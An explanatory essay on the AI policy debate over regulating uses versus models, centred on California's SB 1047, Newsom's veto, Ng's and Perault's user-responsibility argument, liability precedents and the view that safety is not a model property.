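# The argument for regulating AI uses instead of AI models

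## What SB 1047 required and why it was vetoed

"Regulate uses, not models" is a slogan in the debate over how governments should control the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters want the law to restrict harmful uses of AI, such as committing fraud or screening job applicants unfairly, and to leave companies free to build and release AI systems. Its critics think the most capable systems are dangerous enough that the companies building them should have legal duties before anyone has done harm. The best-known fight between the two sides was over Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the California legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. The bill's opponents included Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that the law should hold the user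 of a tool responsible, rather than its maker.

### From training to misuse

A model is a trained AI system, stored as a file of learned numbers called weights, that people can use for many purposes. The developer is the organisation that trains it. Suppose a developer spends months training a model in a data centre. Its engineers then test what the model can do, including whether it can help someone break into a computer network. They may also use it inside the company before any customer has access, for example to write code, which is called internal deployment.

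The developer then releases the model. It can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access over the internet, which lets it watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter this "open-weight" model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. A second company, the deployer, builds the model into a product, such as a program that drafts a bank's letters to its customers. Finally, somebody uses that program, or the model directly, to write ten thousand fraudulent letters.

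A legislature can act at any point along this path. It can make the developer guard the weights against theft, run tests before release, or hold back a model that fails them. These are model rules, which bind a developer because of what it trains or releases, whatever the customer does with it. The legislature can also set standards for the bank's letter-writing program or punish the fraudster. These are use rules, which apply to a particular application or act. A country can have both kinds, but the slogan is a claim that it should have only use rules.

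Rules for AI models usually use a compute threshold to determine which models they cover. The threshold is a number of calculations (FLOP) used in training, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can work it out before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, and because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. The aim is to cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. But the number of calculations is only an indirect measure of danger, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly for that reason.

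### What the final bill required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and it went through ten amended versions in six months. Much of the criticism that people still repeat is about the earlier versions. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

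Because a model had to meet both tests, the amount of computing that brought it under the bill depended on the price of computing. The two figures meet at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. Below that price, 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, so the bill would not apply. At half the price, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations before it did. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute figure every year, but it could not have changed the $100 million floor, which rose only with inflation.

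Companies often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on extra data. A company that did this to a covered model became a developer in its own right only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The original developer had to consider what others might do to copies of its model. Read literally, the bill's definition of a "derivative" includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which leaves copies fine-tuned for $10 million or less in no category. This looks like a drafting error, since the bill elsewhere required the developer's testing to address modifications after training in general, including the removal of safeguards.

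Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make a "full shutdown" possible, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, how it would test whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and when it would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

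The bill also required the developer, before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited releasing the model or using it, even internally, except for testing. Developers did not need the state's permission, and *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, stressed that the bill created no licensing regime.

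The shutdown duty covered only the training run and the copies and derivatives of the model that the developer controlled. It alarmed people who work with open-weight models because it sounded as if developers would need a way to shut down every downloaded copy. A company that had published its weights would have had to be able to shut down the model on its own servers, but not the copies other people were running, which are the hardest to recall. SB 53, the lighter law that California passed in 2025, dropped the shutdown duty, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted when it considered the bill.

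The bill also required each developer, from January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers had 72 hours to report any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of weights, the failure of a key control, or a model acting without a user's request. The bill barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers, and it required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model.

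### Critical harm and liability

The bill's requirements were all meant to prevent critical harm. This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. The same thresholds applied when a model acted with limited human oversight and did something that, if a person did it, would be a serious crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The definition also included other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes or ordinary fraud.

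Under the bill, harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere did not count. This exclusion was close to a test of marginal risk, the AI policy term for the risk a model adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. But the bill was stricter in one respect. "Elsewhere" meant sources other than covered models, so a developer could not defend its model by showing that a rival's frontier model gave out the same instructions.

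A catastrophe did not by itself make the developer liable. The Attorney General had to show that the company had violated the act, which for most purposes meant showing that it had not taken reasonable care. A court would consider the quality of the company's protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. Civil penalties were available where a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, they could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations, 30 percent. For a model just over the threshold, these limits come to about $10 million and $30 million, far less than a harm of $500 million, but the Attorney General could also seek damages.

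Two smaller provisions bear directly on the slogan. The bill would have voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability under the act onto customers in exchange for access, so a company could not have used its terms of service to avoid that liability. It also would have left every other law in force, so a person who used a model to attack a power station would have been as guilty as before. SB 1047 would have added rules on models to the existing rules on uses, and its supporters never proposed replacing one with the other.

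### What the August amendments removed

Wiener agreed to many changes to the bill in mid-August 2024. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, lists them. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so his account is sympathetic to the bill, but the final text confirms its main points.

Earlier drafts would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. Later amendments removed both provisions. The perjury clause had prompted some of the most exaggerated claims about the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes critics who warned that developers would go to jail for mistakes about the safety of their models. The clause was easy to attack, but perjury requires a knowing falsehood,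 so an honest mistake would not have qualified.

The amendments also replaced the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk with a duty to take "reasonable care", which means behaving as a reasonable person would in the developer's position. Courts have applied this standard to negligence for centuries. Brookings judged that the change would probably mean less rigour about safety and more legal certainty, which seems fair.

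The most important change for the argument over uses and models was that the August text removed civil penalties for violations, such as skipping tests, that led to no harm and no imminent risk. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction, but Calvin himself describes the bar for one as high. The bill that reached Newsom was therefore already somewhat closer to what its critics wanted. Developers still had duties to meet in advance, but they would mostly be fined only after harm or something close to it.

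Some revisions made the bill stricter for developers. The draft before the Assembly committee in June delayed independent audits until 2028, but the final bill moved them up to 2026. The August changes also required developers to publish their protocols instead of only sending them to the regulator.

### The votes and the two camps

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), the official record, which names the members on each side. Other published counts differ. CalMatters (2024) reported 48–15, the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported 41–9, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave 49–15. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so the newspaper probably reported the count from when the bill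 reached that number, before the remaining members had voted.

The Senate had approved an earlier version in May by 32–1. It accepted the Assembly's amendments on August 29 by 30–9, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Wiener's office gave the count as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The bill passed comfortably by either count, but opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine since May, even though the bill had become milder.

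Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet also opposed it. KQED reported that many startups, several Democratic members of the US House of Representatives and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li did too. The bill's sponsors were the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, endorsed it. In the spring, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* also listed a number of technology companies and labour organisations as supporters.

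### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Earlier that month he had told an industry conference that it could have a "chilling effect on the industry", CBS News reported. His official explanation, the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), focuses less on business than on how a law should identify dangerous cases. The message mixes two objections that call for different laws, so it only partly endorses regulating uses, though people often cite it as an endorsement.

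One of Newsom's objections was that the bill did not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. This is the argument for regulating uses. The same model may sort holiday photographs and help run a power grid, and on this view the law should regulate the second use.

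The objection is weaker than it sounds when checked against the bill's text. The bank with its letter-writing program would have had no duties under SB 1047 unless it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. The standards applied to the developer and concerned mass casualties and damage on the scale of $500 million, whatever basic functions the model also performed. Rules for high-risk environments work on hospitals, banks and utilities because regulators can identify them and hold them to account. But the weapons and cyberattacks in the bill's definition of critical harm would mostly come from people who do not tell regulators what they deploy, and Newsom did not explain how a rule based on where a model is deployed would reach them. He is right, however, that the bill did nothing about a badly chosen use of a large model in a hospital or a court, unless the result was a catastrophe.

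Newsom's other objection was about size. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. The bill's text supports this objection. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the $100 million floor would still have excluded cheaper models, however dangerous, unless the legislature amended the law. The Assembly committee had presented that same floor as a virtue because it reassured startups that small developers would be left alone.

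If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, legislatures should test models for what they can do and regulate the dangerous ones at any size. Such a law would still regulate models rather than uses, and it could cover more developers than SB 1047 did. Newsom partly acknowledges this when he describes the alternative to a compute threshold as evaluating a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors". Wiener complained that Newsom accused the bill of both going too far and not going far enough. Both objections can be right, because a compute threshold that is a poor proxy for danger can cover harmless models and miss harmful ones. But someone who agrees with both still has to decide which law to write, and Newsom left that open.

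Newsom also accepted two points that many opponents of model rules would not. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails". He also thought states could have a role in addressing risks to national security, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. But he insisted that any such law be based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and pointed to the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was then developing. The bill already required developers to consider that institute's guidance, and required the state's own guidance to be consistent with it. Newsom did not say what further evidence would have been enough.

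Some observers doubted that these were his real reasons. The blogger TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, refused to believe that Newsom thought the bill too narrow, and found lobbying and political calculation more plausible. That may be right, but Newsom's motives don't affect whether his objections are sound. He noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI in the previous 30 days, which is regulation by use, but he also enlisted Li and other experts to help develop guardrails for powerful models themselves.

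### What opponents offered in its place

Opponents who wanted no model rules at all proposed measures that would apply after a model's release to deal with the harms the bill described. One proposal was application rules, which would set specific duties for AI used in medicine, lending, hiring or infrastructure, where a regulator can see what the system is for and who might get hurt. Another was to enforce existing law. Fraud, hacking and making biological weapons are crimes whatever tools the criminal uses, and people who are harmed can sue.

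The remaining proposal is to build defences, which do not depend on finding or deterring a culprit. Software companies can repair the flaws that an AI-assisted hacker would exploit, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for the ingredients of a pathogen. If enough of this is done in time, someone who misuses a capable model will do less damage, and it will matter less who trained the model.

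## The claim that the user is responsible, not the toolmaker

These proposals rest on the view that when somebody does harm with a tool, the fault lies with that person and not with the tool's maker. Ng gave the view its best-known form. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an open letter he wrote after the Senate's first vote on SB 1047, he compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If a law made manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor harmfully, he wrote, they would close or make motors too small to be much use, and the public would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. He used the motor example again in *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), a TIME essay published the day after the Assembly passed the bill, and added that a computer manufacturer cannot guarantee that no criminal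 will use its machines to hack into a bank.

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) compares AI to a hammer. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, he argues, the law punishes the attacker, and nobody writes separate rules for making hammers. He also points out that lawmakers put no burdens on TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet, or on HTTP and SMTP, the equivalents for websites and email. They held people accountable for what they did with these technologies, and the internet flourished.

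The argument that Ng and Perault share has four steps:

1. A general-purpose tool has no fixed purpose, and its good uses far outnumber its bad ones.
2. The maker of such a tool cannot control what other people do with it.
3. Blame for a harm should follow control over the act that caused it.
4. So the law should put its duties and penalties on the people who use the tool, and should not make its maker answer for what they do.

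Hardly anyone disputes the first step, that AI models are general-purpose. Even Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who disagrees with Ng about liability, describes today's large models as "among the most general-purpose technologies ever devised" in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The argument's problems begin with the second step.

### How much control a developer has

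Ng supports the second step by pointing out that no provider can guarantee that nobody will ever misuse its technology. Almost nobody can guarantee anything of the kind, but some providers have more control over misuse than others. A motor manufacturer loses control of a motor once it is sold, whereas a developer that sells access to its model over the internet can still refuse a request or close an account. Ramakrishnan notes that developers also have substantial though imperfect control over how a model responds, because they can train it on examples of good answers and on written principles of behaviour.

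Ng knows about these safeguards and thinks they are weak. In his letter, he cites "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to withhold, and the lack of any known defence against people who fine-tune the safeguards out of an open-weight model. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming*, similarly said that companies releasing open-source code cannot realistically track what others change in it. The second step is therefore close to true of an open-weight model after its release, but it is a poor description of a model on the developer's own servers, where a safeguard that stops most misuse is worth having even if it does not stop all of it. Every developer also has full control over whether to release the model at all.

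### Motors and explosives

American courts mostly agree with Ng about motors. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), which Ramakrishnan cites, the California Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a non-defective component liable for the dangers of the finished product, partly because manufacturers probably could not insure against the unknown hazards of every product that might contain their parts. Courts have also ruled that car dealers do not have to check whether a customer has a driving licence.

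Ramakrishnan thinks a similar restraint makes sense for much AI misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. In another example, a university carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases and misdiagnoses a patient. If developers had to pay in such cases even when they had done nothing wrong, they would have a reason to stop offering programming lessons and medical models. But he calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", and he cites Ng as appearing to hold it. Courts have narrowed the duty of care for particular products where a broad duty would do more harm than good, but they have not excused toolmakers as a class.

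Ng's example of a guided bomb includes the motor but leaves out the explosive. Explosives are also a general-purpose technology, used in quarrying, mining and demolition. By Ng's reasoning, the law should regulate the people who use explosives and leave the manufacturers alone. But US federal law requires a licence to manufacture, import or deal in explosives, and a licence or permit to buy them. Since 1996 it has also required manufacturers of plastic explosives to add a detectable chemical. This rule governs how the product is made, and its only purpose is to hinder people who misuse it.

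Dangerous pathogens get similar treatment. A US laboratory that wants to keep the anthrax bacterium or the Ebola virus, even for vaccine research, must register with the government, and the FBI vets the staff who will have access.

The obvious difference between these goods and a hammer is how much harm they can do. A person with a hammer can injure a few people before somebody intervenes, while a person with a tonne of explosives or a contagious virus can kill hundreds or more. Hammer attacks are also easier to police after the fact. The attacker has to be near the victim, is usually seen by witnesses and can expect prison, whereas the threat of punishment does little to deter someone who plans to die in the attack or who releases a virus from another country.

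But severe harm and weak policing are not enough to justify regulating the toolmaker, as Ng's example of the computer shows. Hackers do enormous damage with ordinary computers, often from countries that will not extradite them, yet no law makes computer manufacturers screen their customers for criminal intent, probably because it would achieve very little. Hackers and students buy the same laptops, and the manufacturer can neither tell them apart nor build a laptop that runs only harmless programs. Makers of explosives can do more, because they have fewer customers, suspicious orders stand out, and they can add a marker chemical without spoiling the product for quarries.

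So the law tends to regulate a dual-use good at its source when misuse could be catastrophic, when the threat of punishment will not reliably deter users, and when the maker can foresee the misuse and reduce it without too much burden. By these tests, a model resembles a laptop for some misuses and an explosive for others. A developer can hardly tell a fraudster's letter from a bank's, and the police can at least pursue the fraudster. Detailed help with a biological weapon is different, if a model can provide it, because the harm could be enormous, few honest users need such help, and a developer can test for it and train the model to refuse. Ng's argument is therefore stronger for everyday misuse, which SB 1047 left alone, than for the catastrophes the bill covered.

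### The historical argument

Perault is right that governments did not regulate the internet's protocols, but protocols are an odd precedent for a commercial product. A protocol is a published set of rules for formatting and sending data, which anyone can follow and which doesn't give anyone a new skill. Perault's main example, the Scientific and Advanced Technology Act of 1992, is also weak evidence. Most of that law dealt with training technicians at community colleges, and its internet provision let the National Science Foundation support networks that also carried commercial traffic. Congress had no particular reason to regulate TCP/IP in it. The hands-off approach also had drawbacks. The original email protocol, SMTP, had no way to check that a message really came from the address on it, and spammers and fraudsters have exploited that gap ever since.

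Governments have also controlled some technologies at the source. Until 1996, for example, the United States classed most strong encryption software as a munition, and programmers needed a licence to export it. The government had largely abandoned those controls by 2000, after similar software became available abroad. Perault could fairly cite the episode as a warning that controls on software may fail, but it does not fit his claim that governments regulate how people use technology, not how they make it.

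### The shield for gun makers

Perault adds that a murderer is guilty whatever the weapon. This is correct, but the law does not treat all weapons alike, and American gun law shows how the user-responsibility argument can become a legal rule. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. The statute, codified as *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), states that these businesses "are not, and should not, be liable" for criminal misuse of guns that work as designed. It puts Ng's third step into law by treating a deliberate criminal shooting as the sole legal cause of an injury, even where a design defect contributed.

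The shield has exceptions. A victim can still sue a seller that supplied a gun to someone it knew, or should have known, was likely to use it dangerously. Lawyers call this negligent entrustment. The nearest AI equivalent would be a developer that keeps selling access to a customer after its own monitoring has shown him planning an attack. A victim can also sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law on sales or marketing, if that violation led to the harm.

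More important for the debate over SB 1047, the shield protects only manufacturers with a federal licence. Among its reasons for the shield, Congress cited the constitutional right to bear arms and the fact that federal, state and local laws already "heavily regulated" the making and selling of guns. Gun makers therefore escape most liability for what criminals do, but they must still follow rules on their own business. The act is a precedent for the limits on liability that opponents of model rules want, but a counterexample to their case against regulating developers.

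This distinction matters because the Trump administration has proposed similar protection for AI developers. In March 2026 it told Congress that states should not penalise developers when third parties use their products unlawfully, and "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, compared the possible liability shield to the one for gun makers. The gun statute assumes that the maker has a licence, whereas the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks national security agencies to understand what frontier models can do and to make plans in consultation with their developers.

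A shield of this kind would also need a boundary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* points out that someone has to decide where a company's duty to design its product safely ends and liability for other people's conduct begins. If a model helps a criminal because its developer skipped an obvious safeguard, the case involves both unsafe design and another person's conduct.

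Other politicians want to move liability towards developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

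### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists who study law usually care less about who deserves blame than about who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. They call that party the least-cost avoider and would give it the legal duty because this minimizes society's total cost of accidents and precautions.

Suppose misuse of a model is expected to cause $10 million of harm, spread evenly over the customers of 1,000 deployers. The developer could halve the harm by spending $1 million on a better safeguard. The deployers could also halve it, but each would have to spend $20,000 on its own checks, or $20 million in total. Since either approach prevents $5 million of harm, society gains $4 million if the developer acts and loses $15 million if the deployers do, so the developer should have the duty.

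If the law nevertheless made only the deployers liable, they would probably do nothing. Each faces $10,000 of expected harm and would have to spend $20,000 to reduce it to $5,000, so they would pay the damages instead and the total harm would stay at $10 million. The developer might still build the safeguard and add $1,000 to each deployer's bill, which every deployer should be willing to pay to save $5,000. But this works only with customers who expect to pay for the harm. A fraudster who does not expect to be caught will not pay extra for a model that refuses to help with fraud.

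Now suppose each deployer can run an adequate check for $500, perhaps because it already knows its customers. The deployers' total cost drops to $500,000, half of what the developer would spend, so the deployers should have the duty. The duty could also shift to them if the developer's safeguard blocked honest uses. If those uses were worth $6 million, the safeguard's total cost would be $7 million, and it would save only $5 million.

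Jack Solowey, writing for the Cato Institute in 2024, gave the realistic example of a brokerage that uses a general-purpose model. The brokerage is much better placed than the model's developer to prevent breaches of securities law, because it has a compliance department and knows what it is using the model for.

In practice nobody has such neat figures. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal research group LawAI, gives the example of a user who relies on false medical advice from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. As a starting point, the paper suggests holding developers and deployers responsible for unpredictable failures of the system, and users responsible for deliberate misuse.

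The suggestion about deliberate misuse seems to favour Ng. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Principles for product liability with application to AI* explains the logic well. Changing a design is often an efficient way to prevent mistakes, because one change can save thousands of users from having to be careful all the time. But a malicious user could avoid the harm without any effort by not being malicious, while the designer has to defeat an opponent who adapts.

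This reasoning works only if the cheapest avoider is someone who will respond to the law. A terrorist can easily prevent his own attack, but he has already decided not to. *Mapping AI Policy* makes the related point that ordinary enforcement needs a defendant whom a court can reach, which rules out many foreign and anonymous attackers. It adds that the likelihood of punishment deters people far more than its severity. It is therefore more useful to compare only those whom the law can influence. For a small fraud, that may still include the user as the cheapest avoider. For an attack from abroad, the cheapest avoider could be the developer, the company that runs the target, or both. Which of them can act more cheaply is a question of fact that can't be answered from the principle.

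### Whether SB 1047 made developers answer for any misuse

Ng's hypothetical law would make a motor manufacturer liable if anyone used a motor harmfully. Lawyers call this strict liability, meaning that the maker pays even if it took every precaution. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* similarly compared SB 1047 to holding engine designers "automatically liable" for any unreasonably dangerous product that somebody later built around a sound engine.

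The final bill instead set reasonable care as its general standard. Its definition of critical harm excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially added to that software's ability to cause the harm. A similar law for motors would cover only the few most powerful ones, not those in blenders. It would require their makers to take reasonable care that their products did not help anyone kill large numbers of people, and would let the state sue a careless maker.

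Ng's complaint was better founded in *Blenders Versus Bombs* than in his later TIME essay. In the first piece he attacked the idea of a "hazardous capability", a term that later versions of the bill dropped, and the bill still required developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety. By the time of the TIME essay, the standard had changed to reasonable care, but he still objected that no company can guarantee how others will use its product.

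The critics of SB 1047 were partly right, because a criminal's decision to misuse a model would not by itself have excused its developer. CalChamber worried about a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer never used, and the bill did require developers to consider such modifications. Even a sympathetic summary, TheZvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, treats copies that others fine-tune for less than $10 million as the original developer's responsibility. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", and that clause does not mention care, so a developer that had tested diligently but reached the wrong conclusion might have breached it.

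Developers would also have had to guess what a court would consider reasonable. An article in Lawfare explains that judges in negligence cases rely heavily on industry standards and established good practice, and frontier AI had few of either in 2024. This vagueness is a fair objection to the law, but a much less serious one than the charge that developers would be liable for whatever anyone did with their models.

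### The reply that attacks are already illegal

Supporters of SB 1047 thought the discussion of blame missed the bill's purpose. Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, argued in a Los Angeles Times debate against Lekas that a law against harmful uses would add little, because cyberattacks and the use of biological weapons are already illegal. He wrote that SB 1047 supplied "a way to prevent harm before it occurs".

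This reply exposes a gap between the third and fourth steps of Ng's argument. Even if the attacker deserves all the blame for an attack, others may still have a duty to take precautions. The law requires banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, and this does not imply that banks are to blame for money launderers. A duty to prevent harm requires only that the person who has it can make a difference and that the benefit of the precaution justifies the burden.

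Last made a weaker comparison himself, to the safety tests that makers of cars, aircraft and prescription drugs have to carry out. Crash tests and aircraft certification are mainly meant to find ways a product might fail in normal use. They do not assess what a terrorist could do with a working aeroplane, and SB 1047 was largely about models that do exactly what a malicious user wants.

Medicines are a better precedent. Last's opponent, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, raised the comparison to make the bill sound absurd, likening it to "stopping production of a prescription medication because someone took it illegally or overdosed". US law already does something similar. The Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly limits on how much oxycodone and other tightly controlled drugs manufacturers may produce, and it takes illegal diversion into account. Patients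 still get the drugs under this system, and it doesn't excuse dealers from criminal responsibility.

Lekas had a stronger argument against prevention. He wrote that the bill would in effect force developers to anticipate every possible misuse, when no generally accepted technical standards existed for measuring a frontier model's risks. The duty was narrower than he suggested, because it covered only unreasonable risks of critical harm. But a duty to prevent harm is of little use if the developer cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one before people start using it.

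## Whether a model can be judged safe apart from its use

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a developer usually cannot tell how dangerous a model is by studying only the model. In their view, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who is using it, for what, and with what protections. They published the essay a month after Wiener introduced SB 1047, and thought policymakers had chosen the 10^26 compute threshold rather arbitrarily.

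### What the model cannot know

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text may mention only an urgent deadline and a file to open, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the file or web page, which the criminal never has to show the model. A developer that wanted its model to refuse every phishing request would have to make it refuse to write emails.

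They make the same point about biology. Information on creating pathogens is already on the internet, they argue, and a would-be bioterrorist would have more trouble getting the materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting himself, and spreading the pathogen. A model might help with those steps, but most of his questions would be ordinary ones about synthetic biology. A model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to guarantee that it never helped him.

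Disinformation does not require false statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading part himself.

Even a model that could not be jailbroken would write the email and summarise the story, because nothing in either request looks wrong.

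### What Narayanan and Kapoor recommend

They think defences against misuse should mostly be placed where the attack arrives. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious links. They have since developed this into a broader case for resilience. They also want anyone assessing a model to consider its marginal risk, so that a model is not judged dangerous for repeating what a search engine would find.

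Their other two recommendations concern red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. They think testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do, to warn defenders early. They consider it pointless to ask whether someone can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. They also think outsiders should lead the work, because developers have a reason not to look for some dangerous abilities. A developer that finds its model giving a dangerous answer can train the model to stop, but one that finds its model can run an entire hacking operation may have no such remedy, and would then have to admit to knowingly releasing a hacking tool.

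The essay supports the slogan less than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also think developers morally owe some of the cost of harmful uses, because they profit from the good ones, though they know of no legal way to collect it. They propose requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would place a legal duty on developers that sell access to their own models, since they are hosts.

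### The exceptions and O'Keefe's reply

Even for misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They think it is important that models refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, because it is wrong however it is used. They put memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They also included sexual images of people who had not consented, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether somebody consented. They added that many developers refuse to generate any nude images, and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff.

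That is a large concession, because if it can be worth refusing every nude image to prevent the abusive ones, then a model's lack of context does not rule out preventing misuse at the model level. It means that prevention will also block some legitimate uses, which may be an acceptable loss.

Suppose a model receives a million requests in some field, ten of them from attackers. A filter stops nine of the ten and also blocks 2 percent of the honest requests, or about 20,000. If each mistake costs an honest user one dollar's worth of trouble, the filter costs $20,000. If the attackers are phishing and each request would lead to $100 of harm, the filter prevents only $900 of harm and is a waste. But if each request brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 billion, the filter prevents $900,000 of expected harm. The filter and its ignorance of context are the same in both cases. (The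 sums assume that a blocked attacker gives up, when he might rephrase his request.)

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to the essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the wider system or the setting in which people use it. He writes that choosing the best place takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either approach are unhelpful. The exceptions Narayanan and Kapoor allow already commit them to much of this view. They and O'Keefe can still disagree about how common those exceptions are, which depends on what models can do and how well safeguards work.

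### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers traditionally assess a product's safety in the setting where people will use it, an approach that *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls downstream safety. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the main precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Frontier developers practise upstream safety when they test a general model for dangerous abilities, whatever product it ends up in.

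One of the three engineers advised on an electric motor for cars, a useful comparison with Ng's motor. A car industry standard allows engineers to assess a part separately from any vehicle. But a carmaker might fit one of these motors to each wheel, or use them only at the back, and covering every possible arrangement turned out to be harder than analysing an actual car's design.

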